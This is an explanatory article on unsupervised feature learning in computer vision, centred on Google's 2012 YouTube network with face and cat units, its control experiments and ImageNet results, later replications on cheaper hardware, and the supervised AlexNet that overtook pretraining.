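# Learning visual features without labels, and what it did to forecasts of AI progress

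## What does it mean for a network to learn features without labels?

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output by passing numbers through layers of simple calculations. Engineers choose the network's overall shape, and a training procedure then adjusts its internal numbers, often millions of them, using a large set of examples. In image recognition, the examples were usually pictures that people had labeled with what they showed, such as "cat" or "bus". A network that learns without labels is trained on the pictures alone.

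*Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* (Le, Ranzato and colleagues, 2012) is the best-known early demonstration of learning features without labels from ordinary, unsorted images. The researchers, working at Google and Stanford, trained a very large network on unlabelled frames from YouTube videos and found units in it that responded to faces and to cats. Some observers took this as a reason to expect faster progress in AI. Judging whether they were right requires some knowledge of how such networks learn and what earlier research had achieved.

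### One unit and four pixels

A unit, or neuron, is a number that a network computes from the numbers in the layer below. For example, a unit might be connected to all four pixels of a two-by-two-pixel picture, in which 1 stands for white and 0 for black. The network multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds the results. If every weight starts at 0.1, a picture with a white left column and a black right column gives an output of 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. The designer might want an output of 1 for this picture, because it contains a vertical edge, and 0 for an all-white picture. The training objective is a formula that measures the error, here the squared difference between the actual and the wanted output, which is (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 for the picture with the edge.

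Gradient descent lowers the error in small steps. The gradient for a weight is the rate at which the error changes as the weight changes. The weights on the two black pixels have no effect on this output, so their gradient is zero. For each weight on a white pixel, the gradient is 2 × (0.2 − 1) × 1 = −1.6, and the minus sign means that raising the weight would reduce the error. With a step size of 0.1, both of these weights rise by 0.16, to 0.26, and the output rises to 0.52. The next picture is all white. Its output is 0.72, but the designer wanted 0, so all four weights drop by 0.144, to 0.116 on the left and −0.044 on the right. After many more rounds, the weights settle at 0.5 on the left and −0.5 on the right. The unit now detects one kind of vertical edge without anyone having programmed a rule for edges.

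A feature is a property of the input that a unit, or a combination of units, responds to. In this example, the feature is the edge. A layer is a set of units, and the next layer takes their outputs as its inputs. Real units also pass the weighted sum through a nonlinear function. Without that step, extra layers would add nothing, since a weighted sum of weighted sums is another weighted sum. Programmers find the gradients in a network of several layers using backpropagation, which starts at the output and works backwards one layer at a time. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularized it in 1986, according to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, a history of the field's revival.

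An edge is a low-level feature, while a high-level feature tracks an object category, or part of an object, across changes in position, size and lighting. For example, a unit that detects cats would have to respond both to a black cat on the left of the frame and to a ginger cat half its size on the right, even though the two pictures may share almost no pixel values.

### Three ways to train on one photograph

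In supervised learning, a person might label a photograph of a cat asleep on a sofa with the word "cat". The network outputs a probability for each category on a list, and training raises the probability it assigns to "cat".

Labels of this kind take people a lot of time to produce. ImageNet, which Fei-Fei Li's team published in 2009, holds 14 million images sorted into nearly 22,000 categories. According to Understanding AI, Li and her student Jia Deng first planned to hire undergraduates, but calculated that the job would take more than 18 years. Hiring workers online cut that to two years, with three people checking each image. Li also made a smaller version for an annual contest, with 1,000 categories and 1.4 million images. A good deal of later work uses this version.

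In unsupervised learning, the network receives only the pixels of the cat photograph, so the objective has to come from the pixels too. A designer might train the network to compress the photograph into a short code and rebuild the photograph from that code, or to assign a high probability to photographs like this one and a low probability to random noise.

Self-supervised learning is a kind of unsupervised learning in which the designer makes both a question and its answer out of the data. For example, the designer might cover the head of a cat in a picture and train the network to fill in the missing part, with the hidden pixels as the target. Or the designer might make two copies of the picture, crop one and rotate the other, and train the network to give both the same representation. *Theoretical Foundations of Representation Learning using Unlabeled Data* (Esser, Fleissner and Ghoshdastidar,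 2025) ties the term to such alterations, which encode knowledge about the subject matter. To use rotation, for instance, someone has to know that a rotated cat is still a cat. Learning without labels therefore still depends on human input, both in choosing the alterations and in choosing which pictures to collect.

### Codes, pretraining and probes

An autoencoder is a network trained to rebuild its input from an internal code. Its first half, the encoder f, turns an image x into a code f(x), and its second half, the decoder g, turns the code back into an image. Training minimizes the reconstruction error, which Esser and colleagues write as

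Σ ‖x − g(f(x))‖²,

the squared difference between original and rebuilt image, summed over all the training images. If the network could simply copy its input it would learn nothing of use, so designers restrict the code. Often they allow it fewer numbers than the image has pixels.

Suppose that in every four-pixel training picture, the two pixels in each column are equally bright. Two numbers are then enough to rebuild all four pixels, and a network with a two-number code can reach zero error only if the code carries the brightness of both columns. The code could hold the left and right brightnesses, their sum and difference (the difference is an edge feature), or any other mixture that the decoder can undo. A low reconstruction error therefore guarantees that the information is somewhere in the code, but not that a single unit represents an edge, let alone a cat.

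Features learned in this way can serve as a starting point for further training. In pretraining, engineers train a network on one task or data set, typically a large data set without labels. In fine-tuning, they continue training the same network on another, typically a small data set with labels. They hope the network learns most of what it needs in pretraining, so that a few labels are enough for fine-tuning.

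A linear probe tests the features more directly. The researcher freezes the network's weights and trains only a linear classifier (a weighted sum with a threshold) on the features. If the classifier can separate cats from dogs, the features make that distinction easy to extract. A probe can score well even when the information is spread over hundreds of units. To test a single unit, researchers measure its selectivity, which is how much more strongly it responds to one category than to everything else.

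Esser and colleagues built a small example with the same structure as a probe. The task is to tell which of two intersecting discs in three-dimensional space a point belongs to, given only 15 labelled points. A conventional classifier trained on those 15 reached 70% accuracy. They then used between 10 and 1,000 unlabelled points to learn a way of representing each point with two numbers, and fitted a linear classifier to the representations of the 15 labelled points. Accuracy rose with the number of unlabelled points under a self-supervised method, but not under kernel principal component analysis, an older unsupervised method. One of the two self-supervised versions rotated each point within its own disc, which requires knowing the disc and so uses label information. The other only masked coordinates at random, and its accuracy also rose. More unlabelled data can therefore help, but whether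 it does depends on the objective.

### What unlabelled images had yielded by 2011

Edges came first. In 1996 Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, described a small patch of an image as a sum of templates φᵢ, each multiplied by a coefficient aᵢ, and looked for the templates that minimize

E = Σ (I − Σ aᵢφᵢ)² + λ Σ S(aᵢ/σ).

The first term is the reconstruction error for the patch I, and the second is a penalty. S is a function such as |x| or log(1 + x²), and σ is a scaling constant. The penalty is higher when activity is spread across many coefficients than when it is concentrated in a few. The constant λ sets how much reconstruction error is allowed in exchange for a sparser code, hence the name sparse coding. The penalty narrows the choice among codes that reconstruct the patches equally well. If most four-pixel pictures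 are uniform and only a few contain an edge, the sum-and-difference code has the lower penalty, because the difference is nearly always zero.

Olshausen and Field trained 192 templates on patches of 16 × 16 pixels, cut from ten landscape photographs of the American Northwest. After about 400,000 presentations, the vast majority of the templates had become short, oriented edge patterns at various positions and scales. They resembled the receptive fields of simple cells in the mammalian primary visual cortex, which are the patterns of light those cells respond to. Principal component analysis, which also seeks a compact code but doesn't require sparseness, produced patterns spread across the whole patch. Two general requirements, to keep the information and to use few coefficients, were therefore enough to produce edge detectors from pictures alone. Olshausen and Field acknowledged that their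 method did not account for the more complex responses of cells at later stages of the visual pathway.

Reaching those stages seemed to require more layers, but deep networks were hard to train. Hinton wrote in *Learning multiple layers of representation* that backpropagation required labelled data and did not work well in deep networks. In *Greedy Layer-Wise Training of Deep Networks*, Bengio, Lamblin and colleagues (2006) attributed the difficulty to starting from random weights, from which gradient descent often appeared to get stuck in poor solutions.

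*A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets* (Hinton, Osindero and Teh, 2006) avoided this problem by training one layer at a time. The first step trains a restricted Boltzmann machine, which connects a layer of pixels to a layer of feature units. The machine can compute features from an image or generate an image from features. For each connection, the learning rule compares how often the pixel and feature are on together when the machine is given real images with how often they are on together when it generates its own. It then changes the connection's weight in proportion to the difference, to bring the two frequencies closer together. Once the first pair of layers is trained, its weights are frozen, and the feature values it computes for the training images become the data for the next pair. Repeating this step builds a deep belief network. The paper proves that, under simplifying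 assumptions, each further layer improves a lower bound on the probability the model assigns to the training data.

On a standard test of 10,000 handwritten digits, their network had an error rate of 1.25%, narrowly beating the best general-purpose networks trained by backpropagation (1.5%) and support vector machines (1.4%), the favoured method of the time. The result showed that layer-by-layer training could get a deep network to a good starting point. It can't be credited to unlabelled data alone, because the network's top layer had trained on the digit labels along with the images.

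Three years later the method learned parts of objects. In *Convolutional Deep Belief Networks for Scalable Unsupervised Learning of Hierarchical Representations*, Lee, Grosse and colleagues (2009) made the network convolutional, which means that it applies the same feature detectors at every position in the image and doesn't have to learn an edge separately for each one. They trained the first layer on natural scenes, and it learned edges. Then they trained two more layers on up to 100 images from a single category of Caltech-101, an older collection of about 9,000 pictures. From pictures of faces, the second layer learned parts of faces and the third combined them into larger pieces. To measure selectivity, they tested how well single features distinguished faces, motorbikes and cars, on a scale where 1 is perfect. In the network trained on faces, the average rose from 0.39 in the first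 layer to 0.86 in the second and 0.95 in the third. It also rose in the networks trained on motorbikes (to 0.81) and cars (to 0.87).

The training pictures had no marks to show where the object was, but choosing only pictures of faces had already done much of the sorting. Le and colleagues objected that the images were aligned, homogeneous and from one selected category, which amounts to a degree of supervision. The objection is fair to the headline result, but it does not account for a second experiment in Lee and colleagues' paper, which mixed cars, faces, motorbikes and airplanes without labeling which was which. The network's higher layers still became more specific to one category or another. Even so, the four categories were picked by hand from a collection that Li had checked image by image, so the pictures were far more carefully selected than those on the internet at large.

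### Why researchers expected to need labels

In 2012 Le and colleagues wrote that their result was contrary to "what appears to be a widely-held intuition". They were not neutral judges of how surprising their work was, and they cited no survey, but there were good grounds for expecting that a face detector would need labelled images. People built face detectors by collecting a large set of images labelled as containing faces, often with a box drawn around each face. By Le and colleagues' account, most algorithms for unlabelled images had learned to detect only edges and blobs.

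There was also a reason for doubt in principle, because reconstruction error has no term for recognizing objects such as cats. A network can lower its error by encoding the colour of the sofa, the direction of the light or the blur of the background, and these may account for many more pixels than the cat does. Labels identify which of the many regularities in a picture people care about. Lee, Grosse and colleagues (2011), in *Unsupervised Learning of Hierarchical Representations with Convolutional Deep Belief Networks*, a journal version of the 2009 work, stated the assumption behind the whole approach, which was that object classes leave structure in the pixels, such as wheels for cars and eyes for faces, and that a method that finds this structure will find something useful for recognizing the class. Experiments would have to show whether a network would learn such features before it used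 up its capacity on details like the sofa.

Few people had run that experiment on a large scale. Researchers in this area typically used images of 32 × 32 pixels, and they reduced the size of their models and data sets so that training would finish in a practical time. Le and colleagues conjectured that these reductions partly explained the lack of high-level features. There was also little enthusiasm for large networks. By 2008 many researchers had left neural networks for support vector machines, according to Understanding AI, and Li recalls that the field "did not believe in data".

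### How an experiment can change a forecast

A capability forecast is a dated or probabilistic prediction of what AI systems will be able to do, such as "a 35% chance that by 2020 a program will name the objects in ordinary photographs as well as a person does". An update is a change in such a forecast because of new evidence. An experiment on unlabelled images can lead to an update of this example by providing evidence about what limits progress. If the limit is human labelling, progress depends on the pace of labelling projects like ImageNet. If networks can learn most of what they need from unlabelled images, progress is limited by computing power and the supply of images, and a forecaster may expect both to grow quickly.

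Bayes' rule gives the size of the update, as an example with invented figures shows. A forecaster gives a 25% chance to the hypothesis that raw images suffice. She thinks the 2020 milestone is 50% likely if the hypothesis is true and 30% likely if it is false, so her overall forecast is 0.25 × 50% + 0.75 × 30% = 35%. Then she learns that a network trained without labels contains a face detector. If such a finding had an 80% chance of turning up if the hypothesis is true and a 10% chance if it is false, the odds on the hypothesis rise eightfold, from 1:3 to 8:3, which is a probability of about 73%. Her forecast for 2020 rises only from 35% to about 45%, because the milestone also depends on many other things.

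A colleague who had given the hypothesis 90% from the start would raise their forecast from 48% to just under 50%. Someone who thought a face detector was about as likely to appear whether or not the hypothesis was true, perhaps because faces are common in videos and easy to pick out, would have no reason to change their forecast.

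## How did Google's 2012 network come to respond to faces and cats?

Le and colleagues wanted to know whether a network could learn from unlabelled pictures to have a unit that responds to a single category of thing, such as faces. The question came from neuroscience, where experiments had found cells in the temporal cortex that respond especially strongly to faces or hands. A brain cell that responds to only one category, or even one person, is informally called a "grandmother neuron". If a network could acquire a similar unit, then a baby might in principle learn to group faces together just by seeing many of them, without guidance or reward.

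### Ten million frames

The researchers took only one frame from each of 10 million YouTube videos, which kept near-duplicates out of the data. Each frame was a 200 × 200 pixel colour image, with about 39 times as many pixels as the 32 × 32 images then common in the field. Nobody chose the frames for their content or centred the objects in them.

To estimate how often faces appeared, the team cut 100,000 patches of 60 × 60 pixels from the frames and ran the OpenCV software library's face detector on them, which flagged fewer than 3%. The figure is rough because such detectors make mistakes, but it shows that faces were a small part of the network's input.

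### Filtering, pooling and normalization

The network has three identical stages of three layers each, for nine layers in all. The first layer of each stage is a filtering layer, in which each unit computes a weighted sum over a window of 18 × 18 pixels. A colour pixel has three values, so a unit in the first stage has 18 × 18 × 3 = 972 weights.

A convolutional network would use the same 972 weights at every position in the image. Le and colleagues gave each position its own, partly because the brain has no obvious way to copy weights from one place to another, and partly because unshared weights allow a network to learn tolerance to changes other than shifts in position. This greatly increases the number of weights. The network used eight maps (sheets of units that each cover the whole image), according to the slides for their conference talk. If the windows move one pixel at a time, there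 are 183 × 183 positions, so the first filtering layer needs about 260 million weights to compute its features, compared with 7,776 if the weights were shared. The whole network had about a billion weights, while other large networks of the time had around 10 million. The researchers estimated that the human visual cortex is still a million times larger than their network.

Each pooling unit in the second layer takes a 5 × 5 neighbourhood of filtering units, squares their outputs, adds the squares and takes the square root. This is called L2 pooling because the square root of a sum of squares is an L2 norm. If one filtering unit in the neighbourhood outputs 3 and the rest output 0, the pooling unit outputs 3. If the pattern in the image moves slightly, so that another unit in the neighbourhood outputs 3 instead, the pooling unit still outputs 3.

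The third layer normalizes contrast. It subtracts a weighted average of the nearby outputs from each pooled output, then divides the result by a measure of how strong those nearby outputs are. This way, a faint pattern in a dim part of the image can count for about as much as a strong pattern in a bright part.

The normalized outputs become the input to the next stage, which repeats the three steps. A window in the second stage covers outputs that each summarize a patch of the image, so units in later stages cover larger parts of the image and can respond to combinations of features that earlier stages detected.

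### What the training rewarded

Only the filtering layers learn. The pooling weights are fixed and equal. Each stage has its own autoencoder, which adjusts a set of encoding weights W₁ and a set of decoding weights W₂ to minimize

Σᵢ ( ‖W₂W₁ᵀxᵢ − xᵢ‖² + λ Σⱼ √(ε + Hⱼ(W₁ᵀxᵢ)²) ).

Here xᵢ is the stage's input for the i-th training image, and W₁ᵀxᵢ is the list of filter outputs. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes the sum of the pooling units' outputs. Hⱼ holds the weights of the j-th pooling unit, so each square root is approximately that unit's output. The small constant ε keeps the square root smooth near zero. Le and colleagues set λ, the weight of the penalty, to 0.1. The formula is close to Olshausen and Field's sparse coding, except that the penalty applies to pooled outputs instead of individual ones.

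The two-by-two picture from the previous section, with a white left column and a black right column, shows how the penalty works. Read row by row, its pixels are 1, 0, 1, 0. Suppose each of four filters copies one pixel, and a decoder copies them back. The reconstruction error is zero, and the two filters on the left column output 1. If those two filters are in different pools, the pooled outputs are 1 and 1, and the objective is 0 + 0.1 × (1 + 1) = 0.2. If they are in the same pool, its output is √(1² + 1²) ≈ 1.41, and the objective is about 0.14. Dropping one of them would cut the penalty to 0.1 but leave one pixel wrong by 1, for a total of 1.1. The objective is therefore lowest when both filters are kept and share a pool. The pools have fixed positions, but training can change which filter develops where, and it moves filters that tend to be active together into the same neighbourhood.

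The same arithmetic suggests why a face unit might appear. Suppose nine outputs of an earlier stage, for the edges of eyes, nose and mouth, all equal 1 whenever a face is in the window. Nine separate filters in nine pools could represent them at a penalty of 0.9. A single filter with a weight of 1/3 on each would output 3, from which the decoder could rebuild all nine values, and the penalty would be only 0.3. This saving recurs with every face, so training is more likely to produce a filter for a common arrangement than for a rare one. Le and colleagues did not prove that training must find such a filter. They ran the experiment to see whether it would.

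In his doctoral thesis, *Scalable feature learning*, Le (2013) traced the objective to independent component analysis, an older method that looks for components of the data that vary independently. That method requires its filters to be at right angles to one another, which makes training awkward and limits the number of filters. Le replaced this requirement with the reconstruction term and proved that the two methods are equivalent under certain settings. The new version trains faster and can learn more features than there are input values.

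Google trained all three stages of the 2012 network together on the sum of their objectives, whereas Hinton's deep belief network learned one layer at a time.

### A thousand machines for three days

The model was too large for one machine, so the team wrote DistBelief, a software framework that splits a network across many machines. Each copy of the network ran on 169 machines, each with 16 processor cores. One machine might hold the weights for the left side of the image and another the weights for the centre. Because each unit takes input only from a small window, machines need to exchange numbers mainly where their regions meet.

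Five copies of the network trained at once, each on its own fifth of the frames. A separate group of machines, the parameter servers, held the current version of every weight. Each copy fetched the weights, computed a gradient on 100 images and sent it back to the servers, which used it to update the weights. The copies did not wait for one another, so a slow machine delayed only its own copy. But the other copies could change the weights while one was computing its gradient, so gradients were often slightly out of date when they arrived. Dean, Corrado and colleagues conceded in *Large Scale Distributed Deep Networks*, the paper on DistBelief, that theory gave little assurance that this was safe for networks of this kind, but they found it remarkably effective in practice.

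The speedup from extra machines depended on a network's size and connections. Dean and colleagues trained an image network with 1.7 billion weights more than 12 times as fast on 81 machines as on one. A speech network with 42 million weights, in which every unit connected to every unit in the next layer, trained fastest on eight machines, at 2.2 times its speed on one. With more than eight, communication between the machines slowed training down.

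According to the paper, the run took three days on 1,000 machines with a total of 16,000 cores. The conference slides and Google's announcement, *Using large-scale brain simulations for machine learning and A.I.* (Dean and Ng, 2012), give the time as a week. According to *Google DistBelief paper* (2017), a retrospective on a blog about distributed systems, DistBelief could not spread training over graphics processors and later systems had long surpassed it, although the idea of the parameter server was still in use.

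### Looking for a face unit

After training, the researchers did not know what any of the network's many units responded to. To find one that responded to faces, they used a labelled test set of 37,000 images, made up of 13,026 faces from Labeled Faces in the Wild, a public collection, and random pictures from ImageNet. They resized the images to fit the part of the frame that feeds into a top-layer unit. For each unit, they recorded the lowest and highest outputs, tried 20 evenly spaced thresholds in between, and counted an image as a face if the output exceeded the threshold. A unit's score was its accuracy at its best threshold.

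Faces made up 35.2% of the set, so a program that always answered "no" would be right 64.8% of the time. The best unit in the network was right 81.7% of the time. The researchers then ran the same search for human bodies and for cat faces, on test sets with the same proportion of positive images.

| Accuracy on the test set | Always "no" | Same network, random weights | Best linear filter | Best of the rival trained methods | Best unit in the trained network |
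|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 64.8% | 67.0% | 74.0% | 72.5% | 81.7% |
| Human bodies | 64.8% | 66.5% | 68.1% | 71.2% | 76.7% |
| Cat faces | 64.8% | 66.0% | 67.8% | 68.5% | 74.8% |

The linear filters were patches of training images, used as templates. Le and colleagues drew 100,000 patches at random, compared each with every test image, and kept the most successful, so the 74.0% for faces is roughly the accuracy of the best of 100,000 templates. The other trained methods were ordinary deep autoencoders with three or six layers and K-means, which sorts images into clusters. They had the same 1,000 machines for three days, although K-means worked on images shrunk to 40 × 40 pixels to save computing time. The architecture also mattered, since without the contrast normalization layers the best face unit fell to 78.5% and the best body and cat units fell by about five points each.

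The experiment became famous for cats, which were its weakest result. The best face unit made about half as many errors as always answering "no" (18.3% against 35.2%), while the best cat unit cut the errors by a little over a quarter. This is evidence of modest selectivity. Even the face unit would make a poor face detector in ordinary use. If it is wrong equally often on faces and on other images, and 3% of the patches in a video contain a face, then out of every 100 patches it would flag two or three with faces and about 18 without.

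The researchers also tested whether the unit still responded to faces when the view changed. They shifted ten face images by up to 20 pixels, rescaled them to between 0.4 and 1.6 times their size, and used ten sequences of heads turning through 90 degrees. The unit's average output stayed high enough under these changes for them to call it robust, whereas a template of fixed pixels would fail on a turned head. But ten images is a small sample, and the tests measured average output, not how often the unit could still tell a face from something else.

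Finally, Le and colleagues looked for the inputs that produced the face unit's highest output. They ranked the test images by the output each produced, and the paper shows the top 48. They also started from an arbitrary image and adjusted its pixels by gradient steps, holding their overall magnitude fixed, until the output stopped rising. This produced a blurry but recognizable face, and the same procedure on the cat unit produced a cat's face. They concluded that the network had learned the "concept" of each, which is a larger claim than selectivity alone can support.

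### Was the unit learned, or only found?

The researchers chose the best unit and its best threshold on the same images they used to report its accuracy. Anyone who tries enough units will find one that scores well by chance, so the 81.7% is biased upwards. They could have reduced this bias by choosing the unit on half of the test images and reporting its accuracy on the other half.

Sampling luck is a minor problem here. With 37,000 images, the accuracy of a useless unit would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about a quarter of a percentage point, so even the best of millions of such units would rarely gain two points by luck. A more serious possibility is that, among so many units, some happen to compute a quantity that really does differ between the face pictures and the others, such as the brightness of the centre relative to the edges, for reasons unrelated to training.

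As a control, the researchers ran the same search through the units and thresholds of the network before training, when its weights were still random. The best unit reached 67.0% accuracy. The untrained network had as many units to choose from, so the architecture and the search together account for only about 2 of the 17 points by which the face unit beat always answering "no".

Training might still have produced generally useful features that had nothing to do with faces. To test this, the team used the OpenCV detector to remove every training frame in which it found a face, then trained the network again. The best unit reached only 72.5%, slightly less than the best template. The full advantage of 16.9 points therefore breaks down into roughly 2 points from search and architecture, 5 or 6 from training on frames without faces, and 9 from the faces themselves. The last figure is approximate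 because the detector must have missed some faces and removing frames made the training set smaller. Even so, this experiment is the paper's most direct evidence that the unit came to respond to faces because the training frames contained them.

The two controls also help address a weakness in the test set. The face pictures came from one collection and the other pictures from another, so a unit could have scored well by detecting differences in photographic style. But the randomly weighted network and the network trained without faces could have used the same differences, and they scored much lower. The test for bodies avoids this problem because the pictures with and without bodies came from a single benchmark of black-and-white street scenes.

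Although the network learned to respond to faces without labels, the researchers needed labels at this stage to find the unit that did so. They used thousands of pictures that people had already identified as faces.

### What was behind the 70% improvement?

The paper's abstract ends with a different result, 15.8% accuracy on 22,000 ImageNet categories, "a leap of 70% relative improvement" over the previous best. Dean and Ng repeated the figure in Google's announcement and wrote that "we achieved that by taking advantage of the vast amounts of unlabeled data". The paper's control experiment supports only part of this explanation.

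For this test the researchers placed a classifier for each category on top of the network. Using labelled pictures, they trained the classifiers first and then fine-tuned the whole network. They did this twice, once starting from the features learned without labels and once from random weights. They trained the second network only on labelled ImageNet pictures.

| Accuracy on ImageNet | Previous best | Without unsupervised pretraining | With unsupervised pretraining |
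|---|---|---|---|
| About 10,000 categories (9 million images) | 16.7% | 16.1% | 19.2% |
| About 22,000 categories (14 million images) | 9.3% | 13.6% | 15.8% |

On 22,000 categories, the pretrained network raised accuracy from the previous best of 9.3% to 15.8%, a relative improvement of 70%. The network trained only with labels reached 13.6%, a 46% improvement over the previous best. Pretraining added the remaining 2.2 points, a 16% improvement over the network without it. About two thirds of the total gain therefore came from training a very large network on labelled pictures, and about one third from pretraining.

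The version with 10,000 categories gives stronger evidence for the value of unlabelled data. Trained on labels alone, the large network did slightly worse than the previous best, but pretraining raised its accuracy by 3.1 points, enough to take the lead. This 15% relative improvement over the previous best attracted much less attention. All these comparisons with earlier work are approximate, because Le and colleagues split the images randomly into training and validation halves that differed from those used before. This problem does not affect the comparisons between networks with and without pretraining.

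The two versions suggest that pretraining added two or three points of accuracy on large labelled data sets. That gain can't be credited to the YouTube frames, because for the ImageNet test the researchers pretrained the network on YouTube frames and ImageNet images together. They ignored the labels during pretraining, but people had still selected the ImageNet images by category. The paper has no run with YouTube frames alone, so there is no way to tell how much the random video frames contributed. The pretrained network also had more training in total than the network that started from random weights, which may explain some of its advantage.

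In the DistBelief paper, Dean and colleagues cited the same line of ImageNet results, in which a network with 1.7 billion weights reached an accuracy of over 15%, to show the value of training larger models. They did not mention unlabelled data in making that point. Their summary fits the figures for 22,000 categories better than one focused on unlabelled data.

The network's 15.8% accuracy meant it was wrong about roughly five of every six pictures, but this was still a considerable achievement. A random guess among 22,000 categories would be right less than 0.005% of the time, and some of the categories are hard for non-specialists to tell apart, such as the smooth hammerhead and the smalleye hammerhead, two kinds of shark.

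### Did it take 16,000 cores?

If face units appeared only in networks that a company like Google could afford to train, progress would depend on a few large clusters. Two further experiments tested how much of the scale was necessary. Andrew Ng, who had worked on the original experiment, was involved in both.

In *Emergence of Object-Selective Features in Unsupervised Feature Learning* (2012), Coates, Karpathy and Ng used 30 machines with a total of 240 cores, 1.5% of the number in Google's run, for three days. They downloaded the thumbnails of 1.4 million YouTube videos, converted them to greyscale, and cut out 57 million patches of 32 × 32 pixels at random positions and scales. Most of the patches were clutter. The researchers estimated that far fewer than 0.1% of them, or 57,000 patches, contained a well-framed face.

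Their method was a form of K-means, an extreme case of sparse coding in which the code for each patch may use only one filter. The algorithm alternates between assigning each patch to the filter that reconstructs it best and adjusting each filter to fit the patches assigned to it. They first learned 6,400 filters for blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, and built 128 pools from filters with similar weights. A pool outputs the largest value among its members, so it responds to any of several related patterns. With 16 blocks per patch and 128 pools per block, each patch gives 2,048 numbers. They ran K-means again on these numbers to learn 150,000 second-level features, a step that took nearly all of the computing time.

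A handful of those features responded selectively to faces. Coates and his co-authors measured this with the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high only if a feature flags most of the faces with few false alarms. The best feature scored 86%. A linear classifier trained on the raw pixels of labelled faces scored 77%, and the best feature from K-means applied to whole patches, without the first level, scored 64%. These percentages are not comparable with Google's 81.7%, which measures accuracy on a different test set. The linear classifier was also a weak baseline, because it had only one layer. But the comparisons with single-level K-means here and with single-layer features in the Google experiment both indicate that stacking levels mattered.

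The experiment also counters one objection to the Google result, that the network may have found faces partly because people who film videos tend to put them in the middle of the frame at a convenient size. Random cropping removes most of that help, and a face feature still emerged. Coates and his co-authors concluded that almost any existing feature-learning method would find such features if it could run at a large enough scale. Their evidence and Google's support this for faces. But they did not report cat or body features, and they named extending the result to more kinds of object as the main remaining puzzle.

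A year later, Coates and Ng rebuilt Google's network with co-authors who included a researcher from the chip maker Nvidia. In *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems*, Coates, Huval and colleagues (2013) used graphics processing units (GPUs), chips designed for rendering video games that can do many multiplications at once. ("COTS HPC" stands for commodity off-the-shelf high-performance computing.) They put four GPUs in each server and joined the servers with a very fast network connection, since ordinary cables would have carried data too slowly to keep the chips busy. Three servers could train a network with a billion weights in a couple of days. The Register (2013) put the cost of the hardware at around $20,000, compared with around $1 million for Google's.

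They trained a network with 1.8 billion weights on the central squares of 10 million YouTube thumbnails and searched its units as Le and colleagues had done. The best face unit reached 88.2% and the best body unit 80.2%, both higher than Google's, while the best cat unit reached 73.0%, slightly lower. Before training, the network scored 64.8%, compared with 64.7% for always answering "no". The thumbnails, network size and training details all differed from the original, so the higher scores can't be attributed to any one of them. The results show that the finding could be reproduced on equipment within reach of a university laboratory.

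As printed, the 2012 objective sets no limit on the size of the weights. A network could shrink all its encoding weights by a factor of 1,000 and enlarge its decoding weights to match, which would leave the reconstruction unchanged but make the sparsity penalty almost vanish. Coates and colleagues prevented this in one of their changes by fixing the length of each filter at 1.

They then used all 16 of their servers to train a network with 11.2 billion weights on the same images. Its best units were less selective than those of the smaller network, at 86.5% for faces, 74.5% for bodies and 69.4% for cats. Some tuning improved these figures slightly. Google's team had also found that size had only a weak effect, though over a much narrower range. The *Appendix* by Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2012) shows that the accuracy of the best face unit changed only a little as the number of maps varied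 between 6 and 10.

Scale therefore mattered in some respects but not in others. Coates, Karpathy and Ng had good reason to want tens of millions of patches and a very large number of features, because a system with few features will use them for common patterns and ignore rare ones such as faces. But sixteen thousand processor cores were unnecessary, and increasing the number of weights from 1.8 billion to 11.2 billion did not help. Coates and colleagues wrote in 2013 that they could train networks far larger than Google's but had not yet found an algorithm and architecture that used the extra size to improve results in these tests.

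## Why did training with labels overtake unsupervised pretraining after 2012?

In the autumn of 2012, a few months after Le and colleagues presented their face unit, a network trained entirely with labels won ImageNet's annual contest by a wide margin. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes the network, which became known as AlexNet. It did not use unsupervised pretraining, which Hinton's deep belief networks had made popular six years earlier.

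Entrants in the contest had to sort pictures into 1,000 categories, with five guesses for each picture. According to ImageNet (2012), AlexNet missed with all five guesses on 16.4% of the test pictures when trained only on the supplied data, and on 15.3% when trained with additional labelled pictures from ImageNet. The runner-up, a University of Tokyo team that combined several kinds of hand-designed features, missed on 26.2%. The next two teams came within a percentage point of Tokyo. Both AlexNet entries averaged the predictions of several networks, but a single network, with an error rate of about 18%, would also have won easily.

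AlexNet has five convolutional layers followed by three in which every unit connects to every unit in the layer below. It has about 60 million weights, compared with a billion in Google's network. Its convolutional layers use the same weights at many positions in the image, so the network has 630 million connections. Krizhevsky trained it on about 1.2 million labelled pictures, using two graphics processors for about a week.

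In their conference slides, the AlexNet team described the network as "entirely supervised", with all its feature detectors starting from random noise. They explained in their published paper that they had left out unsupervised pretraining to simplify the experiments. They still expected it to help, especially if networks grew faster than the supply of labelled images. AlexNet showed that the best system of its day could do without pretraining, but the team did not present it as a refutation of the method.

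The paper also reports a test on the version of ImageNet with about 10,000 categories, where unsupervised pretraining had raised the accuracy of Google's network from 16.1% to 19.2%. A slightly deeper AlexNet reached 32.6% with labels alone. The comparison is approximate because the two teams used different training and test splits, but AlexNet's lead of 13 points is more than four times the gain from pretraining.

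### Getting a deep network to train

By 2012 researchers had simpler ways to get the two benefits of unsupervised pretraining. Pretraining started the weights at a point from which gradient descent could make progress, and it reduced overfitting, which is when a network fits the peculiarities of its training examples and does worse on new ones. *Why Does Unsupervised Pre-training Help Deep Learning?* (2010) compared these explanations in extensive simulations and found more support for reduced overfitting.

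Glorot and Bengio (2010), in *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks*, studied what went wrong when training started from random weights. Many networks then used the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any weighted sum into an output between 0 and 1. Its S-shaped curve has a slope of 0.25 at the steepest point and almost zero near the ends. At each layer, backpropagation multiplies the gradient by this slope as well as by the weights. Even at the steepest point, the slopes of four layers together multiply the gradient by 0.25⁴, or about 0.004.

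In a network with four such layers, the outputs of the top layer quickly fell to nearly 0, where the sigmoid curve is almost flat, and this slowed learning in all the layers below. The top layer recovered only after long training, and in a network with five layers it never recovered. Glorot and Bengio suggested that this happens because the features from random weights are useless at first, so training reduces the error by pushing them towards 0. Pretrained features carry useful information from the start, and sigmoid networks that started from them did not get stuck.

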